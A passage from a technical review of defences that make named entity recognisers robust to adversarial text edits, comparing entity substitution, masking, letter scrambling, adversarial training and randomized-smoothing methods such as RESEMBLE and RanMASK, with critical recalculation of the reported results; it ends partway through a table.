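Two recent biomedical studies did raise clean F1 on full training sets by other means. *Persona-Driven Data Augmentation for Disease Name Recognition* (2026) keeps the disease names and changes the text around them, the opposite of entity substitution. GPT-4o rewrote each training document in the style of ten invented people, from a cardiologist to a blogger with a chronic illness. It was told to leave the marked disease names unchanged, and altered at most 1.6% of them. A BioBERT recogniser trained on the originals and the rewrites scored 89.3 on NCBI-disease, up from 87.8, and 73.4 on a rare-disease dataset, up from 71.2. On NCBI-disease, a recogniser trained on 60% of the documents plus their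 rewrites beat one trained on all the originals.

The other study leaves the text unchanged and alters the numbers that represent it inside the network. Chen, Lv and Su (2025), in *RanAT4BIE*, tested several versions of this idea, known as adversarial training. The simplest computes

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2}$$

where x holds the vectors for the words in a sentence, L is the training loss and ε sets the size of the change. The recogniser moves each sentence a small step in the direction that most increases its error, and trains on both the original and the shifted version. Chen, Lv and Su do this for a random half of the training batches, which cuts the computing cost by 25 to 50%. Clean F1 rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on four biomedical datasets, about as much as when they did it for every batch.

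They also say the method improves robustness, but they measured only clean F1. The persona study has the same limitation. Seeing a disease name in ten more contexts might help a recogniser handle new wording, but there is no obvious reason it would help with a new disease name.

### What substitution recovers under attack

Lin and colleagues tested substitution on altered text. Their version, entity switching, replaces each name with a different name of the same type from another training sentence. They also tried mixing up, which joins one sentence, up to and including a name, to whatever follows a name of the same type in another sentence. For example, if the program picks Bari in a sentence that begins "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari" and finds "The mayor of Leeds resigned on Friday", the result is "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari resigned on Friday".

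Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa-CRF, their best recogniser, with each kind of extra data. The table shows F1 on the original OntoNotes test set and its three altered versions.

| Training data | Original | Names swapped | Context replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences only | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| With entity switching | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 59.1 |
| With mixing up | 92.0 | 61.1 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

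The entity swap cost the recogniser 29.0 points, and entity switching won back 1.3 of them. The recovered share is

$$\frac{64.7 - 63.4}{92.4 - 63.4} = \frac{1.3}{29.0} \approx 4\%$$

When both names and context changed, it was 0.6/33.9, or about 2%. The defence lowered the recogniser's score by 1.5 points on the test with only the context replaced and by 1.0 on clean text. On a mixture of clean and swapped sentences, the defence would therefore help only if more than about 43% of the sentences were swapped.

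These differences are small and come from single training runs, so even the 1.3 points could be chance. The development set shows much the same pattern, with a gain of 1.5 points on swapped names and a loss of 1.1 on replaced context. But the same trained models produced both sets of scores, so this doesn't show whether the pattern would recur if Lin and colleagues trained them again.

Entity switching cut the share of replaced names that the recogniser missed altogether from 10.8% to 9.6%. The share with the right span but the wrong type hardly changed, from 14.3% to 14.2%. This second share should have fallen if the extra sentences had taught the recogniser to work out a name's type from its context.

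#### Why reusing training names adds little

Entity switching doesn't introduce any new names. The OntoNotes training data contain the same 12,000 or so distinct name words before and after switching. Only 31% of the distinct name words in the swapped test set are among them, and switching entities in the training data can't raise that share. Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation for why letter scrambling, which does create new strings, worked better.

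Switching puts existing names in new contexts, but the training set already provides much of this variety. It has about 55,000 names, so each name word occurs at least four or five times on average.

Training on the switched sentences also need not teach the recogniser to use the words around a name. Reuters is still an organisation in every one of them, so a recogniser that memorises this can label all the added sentences correctly without using those words. The training does weaken connections between particular names and particular contexts, such as between "Reuters" and "told".

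Zeng and colleagues blanked out either the names or the context in the test sentences and compared how far F1 fell. Before training with substituted entities, a BERT recogniser lost 68 to 76 points without the names and 4 to 21 without the context. After it, the relative importance of the names increased in most cases, even though clean F1 improved. They regard this as a good result because they see the name as the more trustworthy clue, but it is a change in the wrong direction for defending against entity swaps.

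Mixing up made the recogniser less robust. Its recovered share was about −8% when only the names changed and −6% when both the names and the words around them changed. Lin and colleagues suspect that the ungrammatical sentences caused this. That is plausible, since the words to the right of a name in a spliced sentence often don't go with those to its left, and the recogniser may learn to give less weight to one side or the other.

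Lin and colleagues didn't try names from outside the training data. A substitution defence that used Wikidata names could do better than theirs, as long as the test didn't include the same names.

### Training on the attack's own output

Another approach is to run the attack first and train on the sentences it produces. Srinivasan and Vajjala did this with fixed test sets they had altered by shuffling the names and replacing up to three context words per sentence. They trained on 60% of the altered sentences and tested on the other 40%.

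The experiments compared two ways of training on the altered sentences. Fine-tuning continues training an existing recogniser on the altered sentences alone, for four passes through the data. Retraining builds a new recogniser from the original training data and the altered sentences together, in six passes. Fine-tuning suits people who have downloaded a recogniser but don't have its training data. Each cell in the table gives F1 on the altered text, then on the original text.

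| Test set | No defence | Fine-tuned | Retrained | Recovered share, fine-tuned | Recovered share, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, English | 82 / 91 | 87 / 90 | 87 / 90 | 56% | 56% |
| CoNLL-2003, German | 75 / 83 | 81 / 84 | 85 / 89 | 75% | 125% |
| MultiCoNER, Hindi | 48 / 62 | 55 / 64 | 58 / 70 | 50% | 71% |

Retraining beat fine-tuning by a statistically significant margin in German and Hindi, but there was no significant difference in English. Srinivasan and Vajjala suggest that retraining helps more when the original recogniser is weak.

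The recovered shares are more than ten times those from entity switching. But a share of 125% means that the retrained German recogniser scored higher on altered text than the undefended one did on clean text. Resistance to the attack can't explain this, because a recogniser unaffected by the edits would only match its clean score of 83. Something in the extra data must have made the recogniser better in general or made the test easier.

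#### What leakage could explain

The same name can occur in both parts of the 60/40 split. If a name in the 40% part occurs twice overall, its other occurrence has a 60% chance of being in the training part. If it occurs four times, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training part rises to 94%. The recogniser can then label the name from memory.

In the CoNLL comparison by Taillé and colleagues, a BERT recogniser scored 95.7 on names repeated from the training data and 82.2 on entirely new ones. If the split changed a third of the names from new to repeated, that alone would add about 4.5 points to the score, almost as much as the whole English gain on altered text.

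Srinivasan and Vajjala don't mention removing from the original test set the sentences they had edited for training. If they left them in, 60% of the test sentences had an edited copy in the training data. If the German recogniser improved only on those sentences, it would have to gain about 10 points on them, from 83 to 93, to raise the overall score by 6. A score of 93 is ordinary for text that a recogniser has seen in nearly the same form, so leakage could account for the whole rise in clean F1.

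Leakage may not be the only cause of the rise in clean F1. People labelled the test sentences by hand, so the defended recognisers also had more labelled text from the same source as the test than the undefended ones did. Any gain from that extra text is real, but unaltered sentences might have produced it just as well. Clean F1 didn't rise in English despite the same 60/40 split, which also suggests that leakage isn't the full explanation, although a recogniser that already scores 91 has less room to improve.

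A control recogniser, retrained on the same 60% of sentences without the edits and tested on the same 40% with them, would help separate these effects by showing how much the edits contributed.

#### Attacking the training sentences

Jin and colleagues made the altered examples from the training set, so they didn't use test sentences. For each sentence, their program finds the one to three words that matter most to the recogniser. It replaces names with up to ten candidates from the same Wikidata class, and context words with suggestions from the language model GPT-2. It keeps the versions closest in meaning to the original, and the recogniser trains on these.

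The extra training raised F1 under this attack by about 8 points on CoNLL and 18 on OntoNotes. The attack had cut F1 from 98 to 79 on CoNLL, so the training recovered about 42% of the loss. On OntoNotes, the full attack on names and context had cut F1 from 90.3 to 47.5, and a gain of 18 points is again about 42% of the loss. However, Jin and colleagues write the gains as percentages. If they mean relative increases, the training gained only about 6 and 9 points, or 33% and 20% of the losses. They also don't say which of their three OntoNotes attacks the 18 refers to.

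The defence worked better when the training examples had more words changed. Training on BERT-Attack examples raised F1 on CoNLL by 5 instead of 8.

Even the lowest of these recovered shares is well above the 4% from entity switching. The obvious difference is that Jin and colleagues used names from outside the training data and put them where a change was likely to cause an error. But other differences may make their defence look stronger than it is. The names in the attacked test sentences come from the same Wikidata classes as those in the training examples, so the recogniser may already have trained on many of them. This is likely if a class is small. For example, if ten football clubs can replace Manchester United in training, some of the same ten could replace it in the test.

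Jin and colleagues don't make clear whether they generated new attacks against the retrained recogniser or reused the sentences that had fooled the old one. Si and colleagues showed that reused sentences can make even an undefended model look robust. Jin and colleagues also report only F1 under attack for the retrained recognisers, so any loss of accuracy on clean text is unknown.

The abstract of the published version, *Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions* (2023), presents the same gains as improvements to a large language model. According to the detailed description of the experiments, the recogniser was the base version of BERT, which is far smaller than current language models. The gains are therefore weak evidence that this defence would help a recogniser built on a current model.

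### Making the name misleading

A substitute name of the same type still indicates the correct label, so a recogniser can keep relying on names. In 2021, Ghaddar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study showing that entity substitution reduces this reliance. To reduce it, they proposed a training method in which the name itself indicates the wrong type.

The program works on names with at least three context words directly before or after them. In "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari to work for Reuters", this includes Bari and Reuters, which have "to work for" between them, but not Nadia Petrov, which has only "flew from" before the next name. In each pass through the data, each eligible name has an 80% chance of getting a false type, so Bari might get the type "person". The program then adds a vector for "location disguised as person" to the numbers that represent Bari. The sentence's text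 and correct label stay the same.

The training has two goals. The recogniser learns to give the true labels as usual, which means that it has to call Bari a location although its representation now suggests a person. At the same time, the disguise vectors and a small extra output layer learn to produce the false labels, by minimising

$$L_{noisy} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}(y'_i \neq y_i)\,\mathrm{CE}(f'_i, y'_i)$$

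Here yᵢ is the true label of word i, y′ᵢ is the false label, f′ᵢ is the extra layer's output and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. Only words with a false label contribute to the loss. As the substitutions become more convincing, the name becomes a less reliable clue to the entity's type, and the recogniser has to use the context instead.

Ghaddar and colleagues tested this on the larger BERT, using their set of sentences where a name's usual type conflicts with its context and their control set, where the same names appear in their usual sense.

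| Training data | Disguised names | Ordinary test | Conflicting names | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | no | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| CoNLL-2003 | yes | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 |
| OntoNotes | no | 89.9 | 75.4 | 95.1 |
| OntoNotes | yes | 90.1 | 85.8 | 95.2 |

The method closed about half the gap between the conflicting names and the control set, and none of the changes on the other two tests was statistically significant. Entity switching, by contrast, lowered the clean F1 of Lin and colleagues' recogniser by a point, with almost no gain. But their test uses unfamiliar names, whereas the conflicting-name test requires a recogniser to override what it has learned about familiar ones. Better use of context should help with both, but an unfamiliar name also makes the span harder to find, and almost all the spans in the conflicting-name test were easy.

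Freezing the lower half of BERT during fine-tuning, a simpler change, gave part of the improvement. It raised the score on conflicting names to 83.1 after training on CoNLL and 79.8 after training on OntoNotes. Ghaddar and colleagues think that freezing preserves some of BERT's ability to predict hidden words from context.

Another test used a version of CoNLL with names shuffled across types, so a city could replace a person's name but keep the label "person". BERT scored 25.5 on it, and 32.0 after training with disguised names, which recovered about 10% of the score lost to the shuffling. Many sentences don't reveal the type of a missing name. In "James won the league", a club would fit as well as a person, so a recogniser that labels a club there as an organisation is right but loses points. This test therefore understates what the defence can do.

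The gains on conflicting names were smaller in seven other languages, between 1.8 and 5.9 points. For these languages, Ghaddar and colleagues used smaller BERT models and machine-translated the English test sentences, and either could have reduced the gains.

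## Training on masked or scrambled entities

Papers use the name "random masking" for both letter scrambling and mask-token masking. The table shows how each defence changes the example sentence, with ■ standing for BERT's mask token. Both keep the original tags and change only the training data.

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nadia | Petrov | flew | from | Bari | to | work | for | Reuters |
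| Letter scrambling | Xkqoe | Wzbfuh | flew | from | Qoxe | to | work | for | Pgoylrc |
| Mask-token masking (one name) | Nadia | Petrov | flew | from | ■ | to | work | for | Reuters |
| Correct tags | B-PER | I-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O | O | O | B-ORG |

A scrambled name keeps its length, capitals and stop words, so it still gives some hints about the entity's type. For example, "UNICEF" becomes six random capitals and still looks like an abbreviation, and "Bank of England" becomes something like "Vemf of Qrtuosa". The placeholder removes all of these hints.

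### Letter scrambling

Lin and colleagues added scrambled sentences to the OntoNotes training data and retrained RoBERTa-CRF, the recogniser they had also used to test entity switching.

| Test set | Original training data | With letter scrambling | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 92.6 | – |
| Names swapped | 63.4 | 66.3 | 10% |
| Context replaced | 87.2 | 86.4 | −15% |
| Both | 58.5 | 60.0 | 4% |

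The share of the loss recovered was 10% (2.9/29.0) for swapped names and about 4% (1.5/33.9) for both changes together. Scrambling recovered more than twice as much as entity switching, but nine-tenths of the loss remained.

These scores come from single training runs, and the gain on swapped names was smaller on the development set, at 2.2 points. The defence probably brings no gain on clean text. The paper lists a clean development-set F1 of 90.0 without the defence and 90.7 with it, but the precision and recall it gives for the undefended recogniser (91.3 and 90.4) yield an F1 of 90.8.

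Lin and colleagues suggest that scrambling helps by giving the recogniser many more name patterns and, because the strings are unfamiliar, by pushing it to focus on the context. Replacing context words lowered the undefended recogniser's score by 5.2 points and the defended one's by 6.2. This would be expected if the defended recogniser relied more on context, but a one-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

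Lin and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better typing, and the share of swapped names with the right span but the wrong type did fall, from 14.3% to 12.9%. But the share that the recogniser missed altogether fell nearly twice as much, from 10.8% to 8.1%, so most of the improvement was in detecting names. These errors suggest a simpler explanation. Only names are scrambled in the training data, so a recogniser can learn that an odd capitalised string is a name without using the words around it. That rule would also help with unfamiliar foreign names.

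Three experiments could separate the explanations:

- Scramble some context words as well, keeping their O tags, so that an odd string no longer gives away a name. If the gain on swapped names disappears, context was not the cause.
- Hide the names in the test sentences and compare the scores before and after the defence. A recogniser that has learned to use context should improve.
- Test on familiar names whose usual type conflicts with the context, such as Obama the Japanese city. Knowing that odd strings are names is no help there.

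### What a recogniser learns from random names

*A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (Lin, Lu et al., 2020) replaced each name in both the training and test data with a random sequence of words, so that "Putin" might become "the united". It used ACE2005, a dataset with seven entity types.

Replacing all mentions of an entity, such as Putin, with the same string lowered the F1 of a BERT-CRF recogniser from 81.8 to 62.3. Giving each mention its own string lowered it to 51.6. The recogniser could then use only the context, which helped much more with some entity types than others. Its F1 was still 61.8 on persons, but fell from 74.7 to 9.4 on weapons.

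Giving each mention its own string seemed to help with new names, with precision of 49 and recall of 54, compared with 38 and 47 on new names when strings repeated. Lin, Lu and colleagues conclude that repeated names teach a recogniser to memorise instead of learning from context. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scores for unique strings cover the whole test set, where every name is new. The scores for repeated strings cover only the 42% of mentions that did not occur in training, and BERT-CRF did worse on that group even in the original text. Still, the result is a reason to draw a fresh random string for each mention in training.

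ACE2005 labels pronouns and descriptions as well as proper names, whereas CoNLL and OntoNotes label only names. Under the names-only scheme, "Bari" is tagged in "flew from Bari" but "home" is not tagged in "flew from home", although the context is the same. Context can often show what type a name has, but it is much worse at showing whether a word is a name. This limits what a recogniser can learn from any kind of masking on CoNLL or OntoNotes.

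### Hiding whole names

The best evidence that masking makes recognisers use context comes from replacing names with a mask token. Ghaddar and colleagues tested this alongside their method of disguising names. They kept the original sentences in the training data and, for each name that met their rule of three neighbouring context words, added a copy of the sentence with the mask token in place of the name. The example sentence would get one copy hiding Bari and another hiding Reuters. The rule covers 35% of the names in the CoNLL training data and 39% in OntoNotes.

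The table gives F1 for the larger BERT on the ordinary test and on names whose usual type conflicts with the context. Freezing again applies to the lower half of the network.

| Training | CoNLL, ordinary | CoNLL, conflicting | OntoNotes, ordinary | OntoNotes, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.8 | 75.6 | 89.9 | 75.4 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 77.3 |
| Masking and freezing | 92.8 | 85.5 | 89.9 | 80.6 |
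| Masking and disguised names | 92.8 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 87.6 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 88.8 |

On CoNLL, masking alone closed about a third of the score gap between conflicting names and the same names in their usual sense. On OntoNotes it closed only a tenth. Because Lin and colleagues tested scrambling on OntoNotes, the CoNLL result only weakly supports their explanation. With CoNLL training, masking also raised the score on conflicting names from 31.7 to 40.8 for an older network that doesn't fine-tune its pretrained language model.

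Adding masking to disguised names also raised BERT's score slightly on the version of CoNLL with names shuffled across types, from 32.0 to 34.1. Adding freezing as well raised it to 38.6. All three methods together recovered about a fifth of the score lost to shuffling.

Ghaddar and colleagues also examined the network's attention heads, the parts that determine which other words feed into each word's representation. In the top layers of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, almost all heads focused on the name. Fewer did after training with disguised names or with all three methods, which the researchers take as a sign that the network uses context more. Attention is difficult to interpret, however, and Agarwal and colleagues got no clear answer when they used it to compare BERT's reliance on names and context.

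With all three methods, scores on conflicting names rose by 2.8 to 9.9 points in seven other languages, while F1 on the ordinary tests fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Ghaddar and colleagues found the falls statistically insignificant overall, but F1 fell in all seven languages, which would happen only once in 128 times if rises and falls were equally likely.

### Masking the edges of names

Yang and colleagues designed an attack that inserts one word into a sentence, and a defence against it that uses mask tokens. They reasoned that recognisers depend heavily on a name's first and last tokens, which they call its boundary. On English OntoNotes, hiding a boundary token lowered RoBERTa's probability for the correct type by nearly 50%, far more than hiding a token inside the name.

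The attack works like this:

1. Run the recogniser on the sentence and collect the names it finds.
2. Mark every position inside a name or within two words of one as off limits, so that the new word can't split a name or join onto it.
3. Take the first or last token of one of the names and insert it at an allowed position.
4. Run the recogniser again. The attack succeeds if any tag changes, not counting the words next to the insertion.
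5. If no tag changes, hide the original name behind the placeholder and run the recogniser once more. The attack also succeeds if the tag of the inserted word changes.
6. Otherwise, try the next token or position.

The example sentence is too short to have an allowed position for an inserted word. In a longer version, "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari on a cold morning in early spring to work for Reuters", the program could insert a stray "Petrov" after "morning". The attack would succeed if the recogniser then stopped labelling Nadia Petrov as a person. In a real case, putting "Fischer" at the start of a sentence made a recogniser miss the person Paul Fischer.

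Because the attack leaves the original names intact, it avoids most label shift. The test in step 5 is questionable, though. A reader might well take a stray "Petrov" for a person because Nadia Petrov is in the same sentence, and be less sure without her. A recogniser that does the same is using context sensibly, but this counts as a failure. With BERT on English OntoNotes, 55.4% of names produced a failure in step 5, compared with 22.3% in step 4. The sentences are also ungrammatical, so the success rates are weak evidence about ordinary text.

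Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 73.2% of English OntoNotes sentences and 85.5% of Chinese ones. To defend against it, Yang and colleagues hid the first and last tokens of names with probability p during fine-tuning. Most English names have one or two words, so this often hides the entire name. In a longer name, such as China World Trade Center, "World Trade" stays visible.

They also tried dropout, a standard technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero during training. They applied it to the encoder's output for the boundary tokens, just before the layer that assigns tags. They did this because hiding the original name often changed the inserted word's tag but barely changed the encoder's output for that word, which led them to conclude that the final layer was the fragile part.

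The table shows the attack success rate and clean F1 for BERT on OntoNotes. The last two rows compare ordinary training on attacked sentences and FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors. Yang and colleagues ran the attack on each defended recogniser, so the figures aren't distorted by reused attack sentences.

| Defence | English, attack success | English, clean F1 | Chinese, attack success | Chinese, clean F1 |
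|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0) | 73.2% | 89.2 | 85.5% | 85.0 |
| Boundary masking, p = 0.3 | 63.7% | 88.8 | 87.1% | 84.7 |
| Boundary masking, p = 0.5 | 67.7% | 88.3 | 85.4% | 83.6 |
| Boundary masking, p = 0.8 | 69.8% | 83.1 | 71.5% | 63.0 |
| Dropout, p = 0.3 | 70.2% | 88.8 | 85.7% | 85.1 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 70.8% | 88.7 | 84.7% | 85.0 |
| Dropout, p = 0.8 | 75.1% | 87.6 | 80.4% | 84.3 |
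| Training on attacked sentences | 68.6% | 75.4 | 77.7% | 84.1 |
| FreeLB | 70.5% | 89.5 | 86.0% | 85.2 |

Yang and colleagues recommend p = 0.5, but their results don't support that choice. In English, p = 0.3 was better on both attack success rate and F1. In Chinese, p = 0.5 left the attack success rate unchanged and lowered F1 by 1.4 points, while p = 0.3 raised the success rate slightly. Only p = 0.8 lowered the Chinese success rate much, but it made the recogniser far less accurate.

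Part of that last drop may come from the recogniser finding fewer names, not from greater robustness. The attack takes its tokens from the names that the recogniser finds, so it has fewer tokens to use when the recogniser finds fewer names, and cannot work if the recogniser finds none.

They also write that training on attacked sentences did not substantially damage F1. That is true in Chinese, where this training was the most useful defence in the table, but in English F1 fell by 13.8 points. The labels may explain the drop. The inserted word gets an O tag, so the recogniser learns from the English sentences that "Fischer" on its own is not a name. In Chinese, the inserted token is usually a single character, which is less likely to be a name by itself.

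Dropout tended to reduce F1 less than masking, but it also gave less protection against the attack. At p = 0.3 in English, both defences gave an F1 of 88.8, but masking lowered the attack's success rate by 9.5 points and dropout by only 3.0. In Chinese, dropout at p = 0.8 lowered the success rate by about 5 points and F1 by only 0.7, a better trade-off than any of the masking settings. Yang and colleagues don't report how much these numbers vary between training runs, so differences of two or three points may not be meaningful.

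### Masking with other kinds of noise

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhance Robustness of Sequence Labelling with Masked Adversarial Training*, combined masking with small shifts in the word vectors like those Chen, Lv and Su used. They argue that such shifts prepare a recogniser for replacements that resemble the original. In the training sentence "I went to Massachusetts by car", shifting the vector for "Massachusetts" helps with "Connecticut", whose vector is nearby, but not with "Kiyomizu-dera", a temple in Kyoto, even though "went to" makes clear that it is a place.

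Their method picks 6% of the sentences at random and one word in each. It replaces 90% of these words with a placeholder and the other 10% with a different word, usually one that is somewhat similar in meaning. It also shifts the vectors of all words. The recogniser then trains on the original and altered sentences together, by minimising

$$L_{total} = L_{label} + \lambda L'_{adv}$$

where the first term is the usual loss on the original sentences, the second is the loss on the altered ones, and λ is 0.6. The recogniser was an older network with a CRF, and the scores are averages over five runs on CoNLL-2003.

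| Training | Clean F1 | Word-level F1 on unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.20 | 94.29 |
| Masking only | 91.35 | – |
| Vector shifts only | 91.63 | 94.73 |
| Both | 92.12 | 95.12 |

Masking alone gained only 0.15 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs, but it added 0.49 points when combined with vector shifts. For example, "Radio Romania" is an organisation, but "Romania" occurs only as a location in the training data. Ordinary training and vector shifts alone both produced the wrong label, while the combined method gave the correct one with a probability above 0.8.

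Chen, Liu and colleagues didn't test their method under attack. They describe the result as better robustness, but their evidence is higher scores on clean text and on unseen words from the same news source. The method also alters a word of a name in only about one sentence in a hundred, because it can pick any word and about five in six words in CoNLL are context words.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Obfuscation in Named Entity Recognition with Robust SecureBERT Finetuning*, Ahmad, Zhang and Sehar (2026) ran attacks on a system that finds items such as IP addresses, domains and software names in the output of network tools, where an attacker may disguise them. A language model rewrites the output as ordinary sentences, and SecureBERT, a model pretrained on cybersecurity text, then tags the entities with the help of a conditional random field (CRF). For training, they used Claude, Llama and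 Mixtral to produce obfuscated versions of the entities. This method is closer to scrambling letters than to replacing words with mask tokens, but the changes are milder than scrambling and an attacker might use them.

One test altered about 12% of the characters in the entities, for example by changing a zero in an IP address to the letter O. The other inserted symbols and swapped in lookalike characters, turning "google.com" into "go0ogle.com". The version with Mixtral had precision of 0.96, recall of 0.66 and F1 of 0.78 in both tests.

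These numbers don't show that the training helped. Ahmad and colleagues give no score for an undefended system under the same attacks, so we can't calculate how much of the lost performance the training recovered. They write that removing the obfuscated examples from training made the system less robust, but give no figures. Surprisingly, the scores under attack are also practically identical to the system's overall scores. The system rejects any IP address that isn't in the standard format, including one containing the letter O, so recall should have dropped unless the language model repaired the address first.

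### How much to mask

The easiest mistake to avoid is masking the only copy of a sentence. Ghaddar and colleagues kept the originals, and their English scores on clean text didn't suffer. Yang and colleagues describe masking tokens during fine-tuning, and at a masking probability of p = 0.8, few names reached their recogniser intact. Someone who masks in place should start at p = 0.3 or lower. That setting lowered F1 on clean text by at most 0.4 points in either language, but the evidence covers only one model and one collection of text.

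It also helps to choose which names to hide. Agarwal and colleagues tested human annotators on 200 sentences that a context-only recogniser had got wrong. The annotators' majority label was wrong in 55.5% of cases, and in another 21% no label had a majority. Hiding a name in such a sentence teaches the recogniser to guess, or to give a label that doesn't fit the context. The rule of three context words is a crude way to avoid this. Checking a sample of masked sentences by hand would show whether it works for a given dataset.

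A drop in clean F1 on the development set is the clearest sign of too much masking, but precision may fall earlier. The context-only BERT of Agarwal and colleagues had a recall of 64.1 on CoNLL but a precision of only 43.1, because it marked many ordinary words as names. A recogniser that relies too much on context should make the same kind of mistake, such as labelling "home" a location in "flew from home".

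A recogniser that relies on context may also be relying on patterns specific to one dataset. In the CoNLL test data, 32% of organisations occur in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", a pattern that never occurs in the Wikipedia sentences or the older news data that Agarwal and colleagues examined. A recogniser that has learned this pattern will do well on CoNLL without being any better on other text. It is therefore worth testing a masked recogniser on text from another source and on sentences with replaced context words. Letter scrambling lowered Lin and colleagues' score by 0.8 points on sentences with replaced context words.

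## Altering the input at prediction time and voting

Entity substitution and random masking change the training data, while another kind of defence changes the incoming text. It alters several copies of a sentence, runs the model on each and combines the predictions, so that an attacker's edit affects only some of the copies. Researchers have built such defences for tasks like sorting news by topic, and some come with a mathematical guarantee. They are hard to use for entity recognition because the word the attacker changes is often the word that needs a label.

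### Swapping in familiar names

Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, found that BERT models for other language tasks are also sensitive to names. In paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, changing "Facebook" to "Microsoft" in both sentences could reverse the answer. Their defence, RESEMBLE, needs no retraining:

1. Choose one to three familiar names of the relevant type on which the model does well. For organisations, they chose Microsoft, Nasdaq and IBM.
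2. When a text arrives, run an entity tagger to find the names of that type.
3. Make one copy of the text for each familiar name, with that name in place of the original.
4. Run the model on the original and on every copy.
5. Combine the probabilities for each possible answer y:

$$P_R(y) \propto (1-q)\,P(y \mid x) + q\left(P(y \mid x)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_m)\right)^{\frac{1}{M+1}}$$

Here x is the original text, x₁ to x_M are the copies, and q is the probability that the tagger found the names correctly. The second term is a geometric mean, which favours answers that are likely in every version. Because neural networks tend to be overconfident, RESEMBLE also flattens the model's probabilities for the original text before combining them.

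Suppose the model gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.4 on the original pair of sentences and 0.8 on a copy with IBM, and q is 0.9. The geometric means are √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.57 for "paraphrase" and √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35 for "not a paraphrase". After adding the first term and rescaling, "paraphrase" gets about 0.60, so the copy changes the answer from "not a paraphrase" to "paraphrase".

The table shows F1 scores before and after the defence, with one familiar name. Grammar correction uses a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight. Coreference resolution means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. For the last column, a program tried up to 50 names in each text and kept the one that gave the lowest score.

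| Task | Original names | Random names | Worst names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 84.8 → 85.2 | 85.5 → 85.5 | 79.9 → 82.7 |
| Grammar correction | 50.9 → 51.8 | 50.0 → 51.5 | 36.5 → 47.1 |
| Coreference resolution | 76.5 → 76.9 | 76.4 → 76.8 | 60.9 → 68.3 |

On the worst names, the recovered share is 57% for paraphrases, 73% for grammar and 48% for coreference. These figures are probably too high, because the paper doesn't mention repeating the search for the worst names against the defended system. RESEMBLE also lowered scores by 3 to 5 points on the names that had suited the undefended model best. Random names are a fairer test, and the gains on them were at most 1.5 points. The defence did make results steadier across ten sets of random names, reducing the standard deviation from about 1.0 to 0.7 points in both grammar correction and coreference.

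Using one familiar name worked about as well as three, so the method adds at most one run of the model, plus a run of the tagger.

For entity recognition, step 2 is already the whole task. If the tagger misses an unfamiliar name, RESEMBLE makes no copy and the error remains. If the tagger finds Bari but labels it an organisation, the copy reads "flew from IBM", and a recogniser will probably label IBM an organisation because the name is familiar. The label of a familiar name therefore reveals little about the name it replaced.

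### Hiding most of the words

Masking can be done without a tagger. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, propose RanMASK, a method for classifying whole texts. It makes many copies of a text, replaces a random selection of words in each with BERT's placeholder, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. They first train the classifier on texts masked in the same way so that it can handle the missing words.

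The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose a text has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and an attacker has altered d words. There are C(h, k) ways to choose the words to keep, and C(h − d, k) of them avoid every altered word. The chance that a copy keeps at least one altered word is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

When four of 20 words are kept, Δ = 1 − 3,876/4,845 = 0.20 for one altered word and 1 − 3,060/4,845 ≈ 0.37 for two.

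A copy that hides every altered word is the same whether it comes from the clean text or the altered one, so the classifier gives the same answer. The attacker can change only the other votes, which are a share Δ of the total. If the correct class has a share p of the votes on the clean text, it keeps at least p − Δ after the attack, so it always wins if p − Δ is more than half. This holds whatever words the attacker chooses, including misspellings. The program estimates p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a set confidence, usually 95%. Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 copies to classify a text and 5,000 to certify it.

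Zeng and colleagues also try to lower the vote share needed. An attacker can only take away votes that the correct class had, so the loss is at most βΔ, where Δ is the share of copies that keep an altered word and β is the correct class's share among those copies. This bound is valid, but β depends on which words the attacker picks, and they estimate it by p, the correct class's share among all copies.

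| Altered words (20 in the text, 4 kept) | Copies affected | Share needed, p − Δ | Share needed, p − pΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | over 70% | over 62.5% |
| 2 | 37% | over 87% | over 79% |
| 3 | 51% | impossible | impossible |

The looser estimate can certify a text that isn't safe. Suppose 65% of a film review's altered copies vote "positive", including every copy that keeps the word "love", which is 20% of all copies. The estimate certifies the review against one altered word, since 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.52. But if the attacker replaces "love" and all those copies switch, the positive share drops to 45%. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a similar scheme that hides each word independently, and concludes that improving the strict bound requires knowing more than the clean vote share.

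The published results have a second problem. The table gives accuracy on clean text and the median number of altered words that RanMASK reportedly tolerates.

| Words masked | News topics, accuracy | News topics, median | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

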